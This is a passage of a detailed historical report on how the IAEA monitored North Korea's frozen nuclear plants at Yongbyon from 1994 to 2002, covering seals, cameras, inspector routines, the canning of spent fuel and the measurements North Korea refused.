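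| Reprocessing plant, Yongbyon | Shut, except for brief monthly running of some motors | Seals, cameras, short-notice visits and, later, motor sensors |
| 50 MWe reactor, Yongbyon | Unfinished | Visits a few times a year, with photographs |
| 200 MWe reactor, Taechon | Unfinished | Visits a few times a year, with photographs |

The IAEA relied mainly on seals, which it put on equipment and installations throughout the frozen plants and checked frequently. Its *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) gives the clearest public account of where they were, because it lists what North Korea removed or disabled when it ended the freeze. The agency had seals at the reactor, at the spent fuel pond, on fuel fabrication equipment and at the reprocessing plant. Other seals secured nuclear material, including large quantities of uranium scrap and a small amount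 of plutonium oxide powder. The agency also had seals or other devices on 20 damaged spent fuel rods in a dry store at the reactor.

At the end of the freeze, 15 cameras provided 24-hour monitoring, according to an IAEA account of January 2003. They covered places where seals alone would not have been enough, including the reactor, the pond and the reprocessing plant. The cameras recorded onto tapes and memory cards, which inspectors had to collect before they could review the recordings. North Korea agreed to let the IAEA replace its analogue cameras with digital ones, as the agency was then doing worldwide. Inspectors still took home both cards and tapes in December 2002, so both types of camera were probably in use at the time.

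The reprocessing plant was the hardest to monitor, largely because of its mixer-settlers, the motor-driven tanks that separate the plutonium. North Korea told the IAEA that it had to run the mixers often to keep them usable in case the Agreed Framework collapsed. The agency therefore left the area accessible and let operators run the mixers briefly each month while inspectors watched.

Between those sessions, inspectors relied on visits at 20 minutes to an hour's notice to check any equipment or area that North Korea would not let them seal. That was too little time to hide a large operation, but enough to switch off a motor. The GAO reported in 1998 that the IAEA could not be sure that North Korea was keeping to the monthly limit.

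The agency's solution was a set of sensors that detect the vibration and magnetic signals of a running motor. These let inspectors tell whether anyone had run the mixers since their last visit, and for how long. North Korea agreed to a demonstration in January 1996 and later to installation from October 1998. According to the IAEA's 1999 report, the first part of the system was in place by August 1999. So for roughly the first four years of the freeze, inspectors had no continuous record of whether the mixers were running.

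Inspectors used ordinary photographs to monitor the two unfinished reactors. They first took what the agency calls a baseline set, recording how far construction had progressed, then returned a few times a year to take new pictures and compare them. These visits were frequent enough because a reactor takes years to build. A crew might pour some concrete between visits, but it could not finish the building and install the reactor's machinery.

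The comparison was valuable because at least one reactor had been close to completion. In January 1995 the US defense secretary, William Perry, told Congress that North Korea had been expected to finish the 50 MWe reactor in 1995 and the 200 MWe reactor in 1996. But photographs of the sites could not show whether a factory elsewhere was still making parts for the reactors. North Korea said it had stopped making them in July 1993, but the IAEA could not confirm this.

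The agency also intended to photograph the other frozen plants. North Korea agreed in January 1995 to let inspectors photograph a new process line in the reprocessing plant, but the plant's operators were still objecting in December.

### Two inspectors in a guesthouse

The IAEA describes its presence at Yongbyon as continuous, which in practice meant that some inspectors were always in the area, though not always in every plant. Inspectors normally worked in pairs on two-week missions, and each went about three times a year. They lived in a simple guesthouse. Yousry Abushady, the IAEA unit head responsible for the work, recalled that North Koreans treated the inspectors with respect and that they never feared for their safety.

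On a normal day the inspectors visited more than one facility. They told the North Korean authorities the evening before which ones they wanted to see. They also made surprise inspections, which took place within an hour.

Keeping two people there all year on this pattern takes 52 missions, or about 17 inspectors at three missions each. A government can reject inspectors the IAEA proposes, so the agency needed North Korea to approve a long list. North Korea accepted ten more inspectors in early 1995 and agreed to nine more in 1996. The two sides also agreed that the IAEA would submit inspectors' names two weeks in advance, because slow visas had caused delays. Blix described these arrangements in a report attached to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996).

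The IAEA kept more inspectors at Yongbyon when there was more to monitor. It had three or four there while a US team was packing the spent fuel into cans. According to its 1997 report, the agency normally had four inspectors at the site and rotated them every few weeks. As the canning neared its end in March 1999, the agency decided it could reduce the number from three to two.

The two inspectors at Yongbyon were checking for changes in plants that were supposed to be idle, which took fewer people than monitoring an operating reactor and reprocessing plant. Seals and cameras covered the hours when the inspectors were elsewhere, but these devices depended on the inspectors' visits. Earlier in 1994, when North Korea was willing to accept seals and cameras but not full inspections, the IAEA had explained to it that safeguards consisted of many related parts, many of which needed regular visits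 by inspectors.

### Inspections at the facilities outside the freeze

North Korea could keep using its other declared facilities. At Yongbyon, these were the Soviet-supplied research reactor, a store for fresh fuel rods, and a critical assembly, which is a small arrangement of nuclear fuel that can sustain a chain reaction at very low power. Pyongyang had a subcritical assembly, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. About 30 other locations around the country held small quantities of nuclear material.

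The Agreed Framework allowed normal inspections of places outside the freeze to resume once North Korea had signed the supply contract for the light-water reactors, which it did in December 1995. In January 1996 North Korea told the IAEA that it could "resume ad hoc and routine inspections", but only at these places, and the inspections began in March. Inspectors had already visited three of the facilities for inspections in the spring of 1995. In March 1996 they also returned to the smaller locations, and by the end of February 1998 they had inspected a number of them.

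Inspectors visited most of the facilities a few times a year, and the fuel rod store more often because it was more important to the nuclear programme. US officials called the return of inspections a "significant symbolic move" and the start of North Korea's gradual return to international safeguards.

At the minor facilities, the terms were closer to those in other countries. North Korea reported to the IAEA how much nuclear material each facility held and let inspectors measure the material to check the figures. At the frozen plants, it supplied no such reports and refused measurements that would have shown how much plutonium the spent fuel contained. Inspectors could therefore account for nuclear material more thoroughly at the minor facilities than at the plants that had made North Korea's plutonium.

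This was consistent with North Korea's legal position on the frozen plants. Even outside the freeze, however, it refused to let inspectors wipe surfaces for radioactive particles, a routine measure at similar facilities elsewhere. In February 1998 it turned down a request for such samples from the research reactor's hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material. It had an obvious reason to be careful, because the dust samples of 1992 had contradicted its declaration.

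The agency nevertheless reported in 1999 that North Korea accepted the inspections outside the freeze "without major difficulties". The agency later asked to examine a laboratory associated with the research reactor, as a first step towards verifying the initial declaration. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Moon 2003), a study by a South Korean diplomat for the US laboratory Sandia, reports that North Korea allowed a visit in January 2002 but not an inspection.

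### How inspectors would have detected a restart

To restart the 5 MWe reactor secretly, North Korea would have had to load about 8,000 fresh fuel rods, because the reactor was empty. The country had that many in storage.

In June 1998, before moving any rods, North Korea told the IAEA that it planned to transfer exactly this many rods to the fresh fuel store in the reactor building, which it described as part of maintaining them. The agency replied that the transfer was incompatible with the purpose of the freeze and that no maintenance required it. The plan looked more serious because North Korea was also preparing maintenance at the reactor and had asked to test the mixer-settlers with liquid. It linked its work at the reprocessing plant to the possibility of reprocessing the spent fuel rods that were not yet in cans. But it was also complaining about slow progress on the light-water reactors,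 so it may have been applying pressure rather than preparing a restart.

If the operators had secretly moved the rods, inspectors would have found them missing at the next count of the store, and might have noticed activity at the reactor before then.

The operators would next have had to load the core, which would have meant breaking seals and working in front of cameras. In 1994, with two machines, they had taken about a month to unload the core, or some 270 rods a day. Inspectors who visited more than one facility a day could have returned to the reactor every two or three days, although they would not have checked every seal each time. If the inspectors had taken a week to notice, the operators could have loaded about 1,900 rods at the 1994 unloading pace, or roughly a quarter of the core.

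The reactor could have started making plutonium only after that. At about 6 kilograms a year, it would have needed some 16 months to make a significant quantity. While running, it would also have released 25 megawatts of heat, which is hard to hide from people who live nearby. Other governments would therefore have had more than a year to respond before the new fuel contained enough plutonium for a bomb, and North Korea would still have had to separate it.

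Reprocessing the spent fuel already in the pond would have been much faster. To get 8 kilograms of plutonium, North Korea would have needed about 2,600 of the old rods. Crews would have had to lift them out in view of the pond cameras and, after the rods had been canned, break the seals on the cans. They would then have had to move the highly radioactive rods in heavy shielding across the river to the reprocessing plant and start up equipment that was also sealed and watched by cameras.

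| Step | What would reveal it | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Moving fresh fuel to the reactor | Count at the fuel store, or activity seen at the reactor | Days to several weeks |
| Loading the core | Broken seals and camera recordings | Up to a week |
| Running the reactor | Visits, and heat leaving the reactor | A few days |
| Removing spent fuel from the pond | Camera recordings and, after canning, broken seals | Up to a week |
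| Starting the reprocessing plant | Broken seals, cameras, short-notice visits and, later, motor sensors | Up to a week |
| Refusing to admit inspectors | The refusal itself | The same day |

These delays are estimates based on the inspectors' routine, since the IAEA did not publish detection times for Yongbyon. At Albright's estimated rate, the plant could have processed 2,600 rods in five to seven weeks. A warning within a week of the first rods leaving the pond would have come at least a month before North Korea had separated 8 kilograms of plutonium. Detection that fast would have been well within the IAEA's three-month goal for spent fuel, but governments would have had only a few weeks to act.

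North Korea would have found it hard to evade detection. Operators learned of a visit the evening before, which gave them a night to stop work and tidy up. They could not have mended a cut seal wire in that time or removed themselves from a recording. A well-forged seal might have passed until the laboratory in Vienna examined it, but the operators would also have had to defeat the cameras watching the same place. Switching off the lights would have left a dark stretch of recording, which inspectors would have had to investigate.

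North Korea could much more easily have run the mixers in the reprocessing plant for longer than the monthly limit, at least before the agency installed the sensors. Without spent fuel to feed into the plant, this would not have produced new plutonium from the rods in the pond, but it might have altered the waste left from earlier reprocessing.

North Korea ended the freeze openly. On 21 December 2002, inspectors told IAEA headquarters in Vienna that it had cut most of the seals at the reactor, and the agency protested publicly. The IAEA had earlier pressed for better communications from Yongbyon so that inspectors could send such reports. North Korea agreed to the improvements in 1996, and the agency reported progress over the next two years.

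### What inspectors saw and what they inferred

The IAEA told the GAO in 1998 that its monitoring gave assurance that North Korea had stopped operations and construction at all five facilities, and it reported on the freeze in similar terms until 2002. US officials agreed. One senior State Department official said in November 1997 that there was "no real problem" with monitoring the freeze in the short term.

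The GAO based its review on IAEA documents, State Department cables and interviews with officials. It did not inspect the plants or try to contact North Korea, and the State Department withheld eight cables from it. The review is good evidence of what the IAEA believed, but the finding that the plants were idle depends mainly on the IAEA's own inspectors.

The inspectors toured the five facilities at the start and kept returning to examine seals, review recordings and attend maintenance work. They also compared photographs of the unfinished reactors. As crews put the rods in the pond into cans, the inspectors took a simple gamma-radiation reading, which confirmed that the rods were spent fuel and not fresh substitutes.

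The inspectors inferred from this that nothing had happened between visits. The reliability of that inference varied from plant to plant. It was very safe for the two large reactors, where any useful amount of construction would have been visible at the next visit. It was also strong for the 5 MWe reactor, because seals, cameras and the count of fresh fuel provided separate checks. The agency was still verifying the fresh fuel stock in December 2002.

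The poor condition of the fuel fabrication plant was evidence that it was not in use, and years of rust would have been harder to fake than an intact seal. North Korea had removed some key components before the freeze, and most of the remaining equipment was in poor repair. In 2002 inspectors saw that the building where workers had once made uranium tetrafluoride, an essential step towards uranium metal, was too corroded to use without extensive repairs.

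The evidence was weakest at the reprocessing plant. In its 1999 report the IAEA said that North Korea still refused to let it seal parts of the process or take samples or measurements to verify that the plant had not operated. Inspectors could see that the plant looked idle, and later they could tell whether the mixer motors had run, but they could not test what was inside the pipes and tanks. Their best evidence that North Korea had not separated more plutonium there came from the pond across the river, where the known spent fuel remained under surveillance. North Korea could have reprocessed fuel during the freeze without disturbing the pond only if it had spent fuel that the inspectors did not know about.

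Kaluba Chitumbo, who headed the IAEA's safeguards operations in the region, said the agency's inspectors had to confirm that the plants at Yongbyon were not operating and verify that nobody had diverted nuclear material, such as spent fuel. The agency could report success only on the first task. In its safeguards reports for 1996, 1997 and 1998, it said it could not rule out diversion in North Korea because it had never been able to verify the country's initial declaration. Even for the 8,000 or so rods in the pond, it had only estimates of their plutonium content.

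## Sealing the spent fuel in cans, 1996 to 2000

The roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods in the pond at Yongbyon needed urgent work because their magnesium cladding was corroding, whereas an idle reactor can be left under seal for years.

### Why the fuel could not stay in open water

In *North Korea's Corroding Fuel* (1994), Albright described two ways water corrodes the cladding. General corrosion wears away the whole surface, at a rate that depends on the water's temperature and alkalinity. Pitting begins at scratches and cracks, and chloride and sulphate in the water speed it up. Rough handling scratches the cladding, and the crews had worked in a hurry in 1994.

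Once a pit goes through the cladding, water reaches the uranium metal inside:

uranium + water → uranium dioxide + hydrogen

The dioxide does not form a protective skin. It cracks as it thickens, which exposes fresh metal. If the hole is small, the hydrogen cannot easily escape, and it reacts with the bare metal under the cladding:

uranium + hydrogen → uranium hydride

Uranium hydride is a brownish powder that can ignite spontaneously in air at room temperature. A coating of oxide can keep it from igniting until someone moves the fuel rod and breaks the coating. The burning powder may then set fire to the rest of the rod and release its radioactivity.

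Rods are much safer under water. Jargal Chimedbazaryn, a former IAEA inspector who corresponded with Shin, Bergner and colleagues for *Nuclear Safety Under Strain* (2026), judged that submerged fuel would not normally ignite and that the main problem would be radioactive caesium leaking into the pond. He thought a fire more likely if the pond lost its water, or if someone took out damaged rods and dried them.

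Britain and France had long experience with this type of fuel, and Albright used it to estimate how long North Korea's rods could last.

| Storage method | Fuel kept in good conditions | North Korea's fuel, as of September 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Pond with purified, chilled, alkaline water | Up to 2 years | Up to 1 year |
| Special canisters inside the pond | Up to 5 years | Several years |
| Dry store | 10 years or more, if the fuel has never been wet | Unproven, because the fuel was already wet |

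The estimates for North Korea assumed that work to improve the storage would start immediately. Albright warned that without this work, North Korea might cite the corrosion as a reason to reprocess the fuel. The argument had some technical basis, because operators elsewhere usually reprocessed such fuel soon after unloading it. North Korea used a version of this argument after ending the freeze. According to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*, North Korea said it would reopen the reprocessing plant to give the fuel "safe storage".

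Corrosion was a good reason to do something about the fuel, but not to reprocess it in North Korea. Better storage or shipment abroad would also have dealt with the danger, without giving North Korea separated plutonium.

### What the first American visitors found

As late as September 1994, North Korea was refusing Western help and saying it could manage the fuel itself. After signing the Agreed Framework, it held a week of technical talks with US officials, which ended on 19 November. According to *U.S., IAEA and North Korea move to implement nuclear deal*, an article in *Arms Control Today*, these were the first US officials to visit Yongbyon.

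The senior American in the group, Robert Alvarez (2003), described the pond as roughly the size of a backyard swimming pool, in a cinder-block building with peeling paint. Sunlight from the windows had fed a layer of algae. Corroded cladding had turned the water milky, and he could barely see a few rods lying untidily in baskets stacked two or three high. The filters were clogged, broken and heavily contaminated.

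The water chemistry was also poor. Western specialists recommended keeping the pond at about 15°C with a pH of 11.5 to 12. In the summer of 1994 it was reportedly about 30°C, with a pH of about 11. The IAEA said the operators did not control chloride or sulphate, the impurities that cause the fastest damage.

The operators had added large amounts of sodium hydroxide (lye) to slow the corrosion. Alvarez thought this could make pinholes in the cladding. But Albright listed pure sodium hydroxide among the recommended treatments, because it makes the water more alkaline. The uncontrolled impurities were a more likely cause of pinholes.

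Near the reactor, the visitors also saw a dry pit that held damaged rods. Alvarez put the number at about 700 and Albright at about 600, while Chimedbazaryn recalled managing only around 200. The way operators sorted the fuel may explain part of the difference between these numbers. Albright reported that when operators found a damaged rod in 1994, they sent its whole basket of about 40 to the pit, which means many of the rods there may have been intact.

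### How crews filled the cans

The United States chose to seal the rods in stainless-steel cans and keep the cans in the pond. US contractors brought the equipment, North Korea supplied the workers, and IAEA inspectors watched. The accounts of Alvarez and Wolfsthal give the main steps:

1. Workers partitioned the pond to create an area of clean water where they could see what they were doing.
2. Using remote tools, they brushed and rinsed each rod under water.
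3. They loaded about 20 rods into each can and closed the lid with a ring of about 20 bolts.
4. Through a valve in the lid, they removed the water and filled the can with argon containing 2 percent oxygen.
5. They placed the can in an underwater rack, and the IAEA put its seals on the racks.

Argon does not react with metal, and the oxygen added to the cans hinders the formation of uranium hydride. Albright noted that, for this reason, moist air is safer for such fuel than moist argon alone.

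The crews filled about 400 cans. At roughly 3 grams of plutonium per rod, each can held about 60 grams, so North Korea would have had to empty some 130 cans to collect one significant quantity.

The cans slowed the corrosion but did not stop it in every can. May, Braun and colleagues (2001) reported in *Verifying the Agreed Framework* that uranium hydride had apparently formed in some cans and that gas had raised the pressure inside. The cans had relief valves. US teams kept returning to Yongbyon to repair leaking cans and maintain the pond's filters.

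Wolfsthal, who had worked at the site for the US Energy Department, said in 2000 that crews had canned 7,924 of the 8,000 rods. The parties agreed to treat the canning as complete. Broken pieces remained at the bottom of the pond, but the IAEA considered the amount too small to pose a significant risk.

The difference of 76 rods would represent about a quarter of a kilogram of plutonium, although 8,000 was a round number. May and colleagues thought that the sludge in the pond might contain as much as a kilogram, since fragments had also come off other rods. A kilogram would be an eighth of a significant quantity, but about ten times as much plutonium as North Korea had declared in 1992.

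Chimedbazaryn considered the canning an exemplary operation that had limited further damage and lowered the risk of fire. He also recalled crews pumping and filtering the pond water, and taking drums of sludge to a storage pit.

### Why the work took four years

The GAO's 1998 review, *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea*, dates the start of canning to April 1996. *A Plutonium Debacle* (2006), an article in The New Individualist, a magazine critical of the deal, dates it to 27 April. Wolfsthal said it started in May. He and the magazine agree that canning ended in April 2000, almost three years late according to the magazine.

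Energy Department officials told the GAO that crews had canned about 95 percent of the fuel by the end of January 1998 and expected to finish that spring. Alvarez wrote that the rods were safely in their cans by October 1997, which is too early. He had moved on to other work before the canning ended, and was probably remembering when most of the rods had been canned.

Money was the main reason for the late start. US and North Korean officials settled the arrangements in January 1995, but Alvarez was still preparing the budget for Congress that autumn. The project cost about $20 million. Republicans had just won control of Congress. Alvarez recalled that their leaders openly wanted to kill the Agreed Framework and approved the money grudgingly. Wolfsthal said that getting the funds was a struggle every year.

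The form of the deal contributed to this resentment. In *Implications of the U.S./North Korean Agreement on Nuclear Issues* (1996), the GAO concluded that the Agreed Framework was a non-binding political agreement, which the president could make without asking Congress first. It noted that such agreements can pressure Congress to pay for commitments it had little part in making.

The slow finish is harder to explain by money or workload. Crews canned about 7,600 rods in the first 21 months, or about 360 a month. At that pace, the last 400 would have taken five or six weeks, but they took more than two years. Badly damaged rods and loose pieces probably took longer to handle. North Korea also had a reason to delay, because sealing the last can would make it harder to repeat its June 1998 hint that it might reprocess the uncanned rods.

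### What inspectors measured, and what North Korea refused

Canning was the best opportunity to examine the fuel, because workers had to handle every rod. The IAEA had planned to measure the plutonium and certain fission products during the work. North Korea refused, saying it was too early under the Agreed Framework for such measurements.

| Check during canning | Result | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
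| Number of rods in each numbered can | Recorded | Whether the count later changed |
| Basic gamma reading of each rod | Allowed | That the rod had been in a reactor |
| Weight of each rod | Allowed | That the rod was uranium metal |
| Weight of the cans | Taken for a quarter to a third of them | Whether the contents later changed in weight |
| Detailed gamma spectrum of each rod | Refused | How long the rod had been in an operating reactor |
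| Plutonium content | Refused | How much plutonium the fuel contained |
| Basket each rod came from | Disputed | Roughly where the rod had been in the core |

Unlike the basic reading, a gamma spectrum sorts the radiation by energy. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so the spectrum shows which isotopes are present and in what proportions. Those proportions depend on the reactor's power while the rod was inside, how long it ran, and how long ago the rod came out. Rods from different parts of the core therefore have different spectra, and inspectors could have recorded each rod's spectrum as its fingerprint.

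Some of the useful isotopes were decaying. Caesium-134, for example, has a half-life of about two years, so half of it had decayed by the time canning began and about seven-eighths by the time it ended. The IAEA warned in 1995 that waiting would reduce accuracy and cost much more if the cans had to be reopened.

The dispute over the baskets also damaged North Korea's case, because the records it had offered in 1994 for reconstructing the core would be useful only if everyone kept track of the baskets. Wolfsthal said that the Americans and the IAEA tried to do this during canning, but that North Korea "constantly made efforts to mix this up". This is an American account of the dispute, but it is consistent with North Korea's refusal to allow the other measurements that could have tested its declaration.

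After the canning, inspectors knew how many rods each can held, and that the rods were made of uranium and had been in a reactor. Any other spent rods from the 5 MWe reactor would have matched that description. The evidence that these were the original rods came almost entirely from the IAEA's seals, with the pond cameras as a second check. If North Korea broke the seals, counting and weighing the rods again could not replace that evidence.

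This weakness mattered little during the freeze. Fresh rods would have failed the gamma check, and North Korea had no other known stock of spent rods to use as substitutes. But if it restarted the reactor, it would eventually have another 8,000.

### Why the fuel stayed in North Korea

Shipping the fuel abroad was technically possible from the start. Albright reported in 1994 that US and British officials thought they could remove it in six to nine months. Japan had been sending similar fuel to Britain for years. A cask could hold up to five tonnes, so the 50 tonnes of fuel might have needed about ten loads, or more if many rods were damaged. The casks weighed 50 to 60 tonnes, and the crane over the pond could reportedly lift only 35 tonnes. A stronger crane or lighter casks would have solved that.

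The fuel stayed because the two governments had agreed that other steps would come first. North Korea would begin sending it away only when the key nuclear components for the first light-water reactor began to arrive, and would finish when that reactor was complete. The components could not arrive until the IAEA had verified North Korea's initial declaration.

This sequence let each government keep what the other wanted most. US officials told the GAO that North Korea saw the delay in verifying its declaration as a way to make Washington keep its promises. The spent fuel gave North Korea stronger leverage, because it could use the plutonium to make bombs if the deal failed. Washington had wanted the fuel sent abroad, but it might have lost the freeze by insisting on immediate removal.

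The United States prepared for the fuel to leave North Korea. The cans' manufacturer, NAC of Atlanta, had designed them to fit inside one of its shipping casks. By 2001 the two governments had still not agreed on a destination. May and colleagues considered Sellafield in Britain the best technical choice because it routinely reprocessed this type of fuel. But Sellafield normally returned the waste to the customer, which would have been awkward in this case. Russia, China and the United States also had plants that could take the fuel.

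By 2000 Wolfsthal expected the first reactor to be finished in about 2010 instead of 2003, with its key nuclear components arriving perhaps in 2007. On that timetable, the first cans would leave Yongbyon 13 years after the fuel came out of the reactor there.

Meanwhile, about 25 kilograms of plutonium remained some 400 metres from a reprocessing plant that North Korea was keeping in working order. The fuel was becoming less dangerous to move as its radioactivity decayed. Alvarez quoted a rough calculation by the physicist Frank von Hippel that by 2003 each rod gave off about one rad of radiation an hour. A fatal dose is several hundred rads received in a short time. Von Hippel concluded that workers could put the rods in barrels of water and truck them away without receiving fatal doses.

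## What North Korea would not let inspectors check at the frozen plants, 1995 to 2002

In January 1995, two months after the monitoring began, an IAEA team returned to North Korea to settle the remaining details. North Korea accepted seals and cameras but refused to let inspectors measure the liquid waste at the reprocessing plant, according to the IAEA's 1995 report. Over the next few years the two sides also argued about the plant's mixers, parts for the unfinished reactors, buildings next to the frozen plants, and dust samples. Some of these disputes affected how well inspectors could tell whether the freeze was holding, while others mattered mainly for finding out what North Korea had done before it.

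### The waste tanks

Moon lists sampling the liquid waste from reprocessing among the agency's main tasks, because the samples would help show how much fuel North Korea had reprocessed in total.

The IAEA had seals and cameras covering waste tanks that contained small amounts of plutonium. But an agency official told the GAO that these were not enough, because the tanks were connected to complicated piping that inspectors could not reach. Someone could pump liquid in or out through a pipe without opening a sealed hatch. North Korea said the valves were closed, but inspectors could not check this, and there might have been other valves and pumps.

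The agency therefore asked to install electromanometers, which are sensitive pressure gauges. Pressure in a liquid depends on depth and density, so inspectors can compare the pressure at two fixed heights to calculate the density, and from that the level. Suppose a tank holds waste 1.3 times as dense as water, and someone removes a tenth of it and tops the tank up with water. The level would be the same, but the density would fall to 1.27 times that of water, and the gauges would record the change. They would not detect a replacement liquid of exactly the same density, so inspectors would still have needed samples.

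North Korea had a possible motive for tampering with the waste tanks. It had blamed the mismatch between its plutonium and its waste on old waste from a 1975 experiment, and mixing other waste into the tanks could have made their contents fit that explanation better. There is no evidence that it did this, but the IAEA complained that it could not tell without the gauges.

North Korea answered that the tanks concerned its 1992 declaration, which the Agreed Framework left until later. This was a reasonable objection to sampling, which would have started the verification that the two governments had postponed, but a weaker one to the gauges, which would mainly have shown whether the waste had changed. The State Department argued that North Korea's promise of "full cooperation" with the monitoring included preserving evidence "by definition". But the GAO pointed out that neither the Agreed Framework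 nor the reactor supply agreement mentioned preserving evidence during the freeze. US officials agreed and said that the duty was implicit.

North Korea never let inspectors install the gauges. The IAEA reported that on 23 and 24 December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and disabled the cameras at the reprocessing plant. Open Nuclear Network (2026), a research organisation in Vienna, found that it was still impossible to establish from open sources how much reprocessing waste North Korea had, what it contained or how it was stored.

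### The mixer-settlers

The IAEA could not seal the mixer-settlers, in which motors stir dissolved fuel with an oily solvent that draws out the plutonium and uranium, because of North Korea's monthly maintenance runs. The agency wanted sensors on the motors because a camera might not have shown whether a motor inside shielded equipment was turning between runs.

This was the only important request about the reprocessing plant that North Korea accepted, and it took a long time to do so. The agency's later reports do not list the mixers among the open disputes.

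The sensors recorded when the motors ran but could not show whether there was liquid in the tanks. That mattered in June 1998, when North Korea asked to carry out a hydraulic test, which would run liquid through the mixer-settlers and might wash away residues from earlier reprocessing. According to its 1998 report, the IAEA discussed procedures for the test but would not approve them until it was sure the test would leave the residues intact. It was still reviewing the procedures that August.

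Accounts differ on whether North Korea maintained the reprocessing plant. Wolfsthal wrote in January 2003 that "no maintenance or operational activities" took place there between 1994 and 2002. But the GAO's 1998 review described the monthly mixer runs as maintenance, and the IAEA reported that a larger round of work began on 27 May 1998. The agency kept three inspectors at Yongbyon that summer, partly to watch this work. Another round followed between May and July 2002, according to the IAEA's *Aplicación del Acuerdo de salvaguardias entre el Organismo y la República Popular* (2002), the Spanish edition of its annual report on North Korea.

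The IAEA's reports are better evidence, because its inspectors watched the work and the agency reported on it within months. Wolfsthal was right, as far as anyone could tell, that North Korea had not operated the plant, but he was wrong about maintenance. The maintenance matters for judging how quickly the plant could restart, because operators had finished working on the equipment only five months before North Korea ended the freeze in December 2002.

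### Graphite blocks and other reactor parts

Inspectors could not use seals or cameras to monitor the parts already made for the two unfinished reactors unless North Korea showed them where the parts were.

The largest items that North Korea would not let inspectors check were the graphite blocks. North Korea said it had made about half the blocks for the 50 MWe reactor and none for the 200 MWe reactor. The GAO found this hard to reconcile with the completion dates William Perry had given, 1995 and 1996. If the 50 MWe reactor had been so close to completion, all its blocks and its fuel-handling machines should have existed.

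North Korea attributed the July 1993 halt in production to its talks with the United States about replacement reactors. This explanation is plausible, and the US completion dates may have been too early, but the IAEA could not rule out a hidden stock.

The graphite blocks would have been heavy but not especially hard to hide. *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration* (Kang 2011) puts the graphite in the much smaller 5 MWe reactor at about 600 tonnes. Half of that would take up roughly 180 cubic metres and fit in one warehouse. Even several times as much would not need an unusual building.

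In January 1997 North Korea accepted that the graphite blocks for the 50 MWe reactor were subject to monitoring, and it showed inspectors about half the number the reactor needed. A year later it showed them more, which suggests the first showing was incomplete. It would not let them take samples. Reactor graphite has to be exceptionally pure, because impurities such as boron absorb neutrons. Without samples, inspectors could not tell whether the blocks were real reactor parts or ordinary graphite.

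In its 2000 report, the IAEA said North Korea was still refusing to let inspectors take samples. In 2002, the agency reported no tangible progress on its main outstanding issues. Any hidden graphite blocks could have shortened construction after the freeze ended, or supplied part of a reactor somewhere else. North Korea could not have used them to finish either reactor secretly, because inspectors photographed both sites several times a year.

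### The support buildings

When the freeze began in November 1994, North Korea said that some technical buildings at the frozen plants were now used for other purposes, so the IAEA did not place them under the freeze. Inspectors were to visit these buildings from time to time under the agreed procedures. Seals were of little use because people were still working inside.

By 1997 North Korea and the IAEA disagreed about what the freeze covered. According to the IAEA's report that year, North Korea said it had frozen buildings "directly related" to its nuclear programme but not those "indirectly related" to it. It would consider visits case by case but would not recognise a right to make them. The agency replied that without the visits it could monitor only the buildings where it already had seals, cameras or inspections.

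US officials told the GAO that they had no evidence North Korea was misusing the buildings. They were concerned that North Korea could later use the same argument to keep inspectors out of more important places.

North Korea slowly gave way on part of the IAEA's request for access. The boiler arrangement of May 1998 allowed visits to some support buildings at the 5 MWe reactor, but that June North Korea was still refusing access to other technical buildings at the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel fabrication plant. In 2001 the IAEA reported that inspectors had entered certain buildings after a long wait, and in August 2002 agency officials visited some of the support buildings at the reactor. The agency did not report that it had gained a general right to enter.

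### Swipe samples

Inspectors take swipe samples by wiping surfaces to collect radioactive particles. Moon notes that these samples could show the order in which North Korea had separated batches of plutonium at the reprocessing plant. With more samples, from places it chose, the agency could have tested the 1992 evidence of several separate reprocessing runs.

The agency had no record of the plant from before its first inspections in 1992, so seals and cameras could not show how the plant had been used until then. Samples could have helped show this, and would also have provided a separate check that the plant had stayed idle during the freeze. North Korea refused to allow swipes or any other samples or measurements there. In September 1994, just before the freeze, it had also refused to let inspectors map the plant's gamma radiation, examine its records or check progress on a new process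 line.

North Korea's general answer was that the safeguards agreement was not fully in force. By August 2000 the IAEA had not been able to take environmental samples even at plants outside the freeze, and it reported no breakthrough in the next two years.

Unlike the missing gauges, this refusal did little immediate harm to the evidence. Laboratories date plutonium using isotopes that decay over many years, and dust can stay in a glove box for a long time if nobody cleans it.

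### How the evidence in the old fuel decayed

The GAO thought reconstructing the 5 MWe reactor's operating history might be the IAEA's most difficult and costly problem in preserving evidence. US Energy Department officials told the GAO that inspectors could measure the plutonium in the spent fuel whenever North Korea allowed it, but that certain fission products would become harder to measure every year.

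The GAO did not name these fission products. Analysts of spent fuel commonly use cerium-144, ruthenium-106 and caesium-134, which decay quickly, together with caesium-137, which decays slowly. The share of an isotope that is left follows from its half-life:

share remaining = 0.5 ^ (years since discharge ÷ half-life in years)

For the rods that North Korea unloaded in May 1994, this gives:

| Isotope | Half-life | After 2 years, as canning began | After 6 years, as canning ended | In December 2002 |
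|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium-144 | 285 days | 17% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Ruthenium-106 | 1 year | 26% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Caesium-134 | 2.1 years | 51% | 13% | 6% |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | 95% | 87% | 82% |

Inspectors needed both kinds of isotope because caesium-137 reflects a rod's total burn-up, while the short-lived isotopes depend mostly on its power in the last year or two. If two rods contained the same amount of caesium-137, but one had run steadily for eight years and the other for five, the second must have run at higher power and would have left the reactor with about 55 percent more ruthenium-106. The 5 MWe reactor did not run steadily, so the real difference would have been less clear, but such a comparison could help distinguish fuel loaded in 1986 from fuel loaded in 1989.

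The second rod would still have 55 percent more ruthenium-106 in 2002, because both rods lose it at the same rate. By then, however, so little would be left that radiation from caesium-137 would mask its signal, and inspectors could no longer make a useful comparison by holding a detector next to the rod. The GAO also mentioned rods discharged before 1994 that might hold important evidence, and their short-lived isotopes had been decaying for longer.

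The alternative was destructive analysis, in which a laboratory cuts up and dissolves pieces of fuel. It can then measure stable isotopes, such as neodymium-148, that build up as the fuel burns. This gives an accurate figure for the total heat a rod produced, but much less information about when the rod produced that heat.

The GAO said destructive analysis would be far more complex and expensive but gave no cost estimate. Crews would probably have to take the rods out of storage, pack them, ship them abroad, and unpack and dismantle them in a shielded laboratory. Each step would need protection against radiation and contamination. North Korea could have avoided most of this by allowing detailed measurements during the canning.

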